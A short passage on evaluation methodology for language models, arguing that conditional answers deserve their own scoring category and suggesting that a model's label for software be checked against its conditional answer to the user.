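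Conditional answers need their own scoring category. Counting them as verdicts raises coverage although the model hasn't chosen, and counting them as abstentions gives the model no credit for being more helpful than a bare label. It would also be sensible to have the model produce a label for the software and a conditional answer for the user, and to check that they agree. For example, the label "indeterminate" doesn't fit a conditional answer whose verdict depends on a fact the user could look up.
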